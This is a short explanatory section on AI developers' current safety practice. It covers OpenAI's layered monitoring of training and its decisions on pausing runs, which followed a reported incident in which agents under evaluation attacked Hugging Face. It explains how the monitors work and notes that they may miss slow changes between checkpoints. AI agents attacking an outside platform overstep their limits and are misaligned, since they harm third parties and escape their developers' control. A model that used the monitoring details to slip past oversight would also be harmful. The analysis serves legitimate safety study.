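### Current practice

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring afterwards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new system has layers much like those described above. Classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff should then pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference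 it monitors.

These monitors look for dangerous actions by the current model and don't compare checkpoints, so they could miss a slow change that hasn't yet led to a suspicious action. But a model that can use tools during training may do damage between two checkpoints, and these monitors cover that risk while checkpoint tests can't.

OpenAI also makes decisions about whole runs. It paused reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run while it ran smaller ones and evaluations. According to its *Safety Systems* page, the company has also published initial guidelines for safety cases for frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to go ahead with.

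OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. People choose these boundaries rather than detecting them in a curve. The company also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

There seems to be no public report of OpenAI using an automatic trigger based on changes between checkpoints. It may have one that it hasn't described, and its statements don't show what other developers do.
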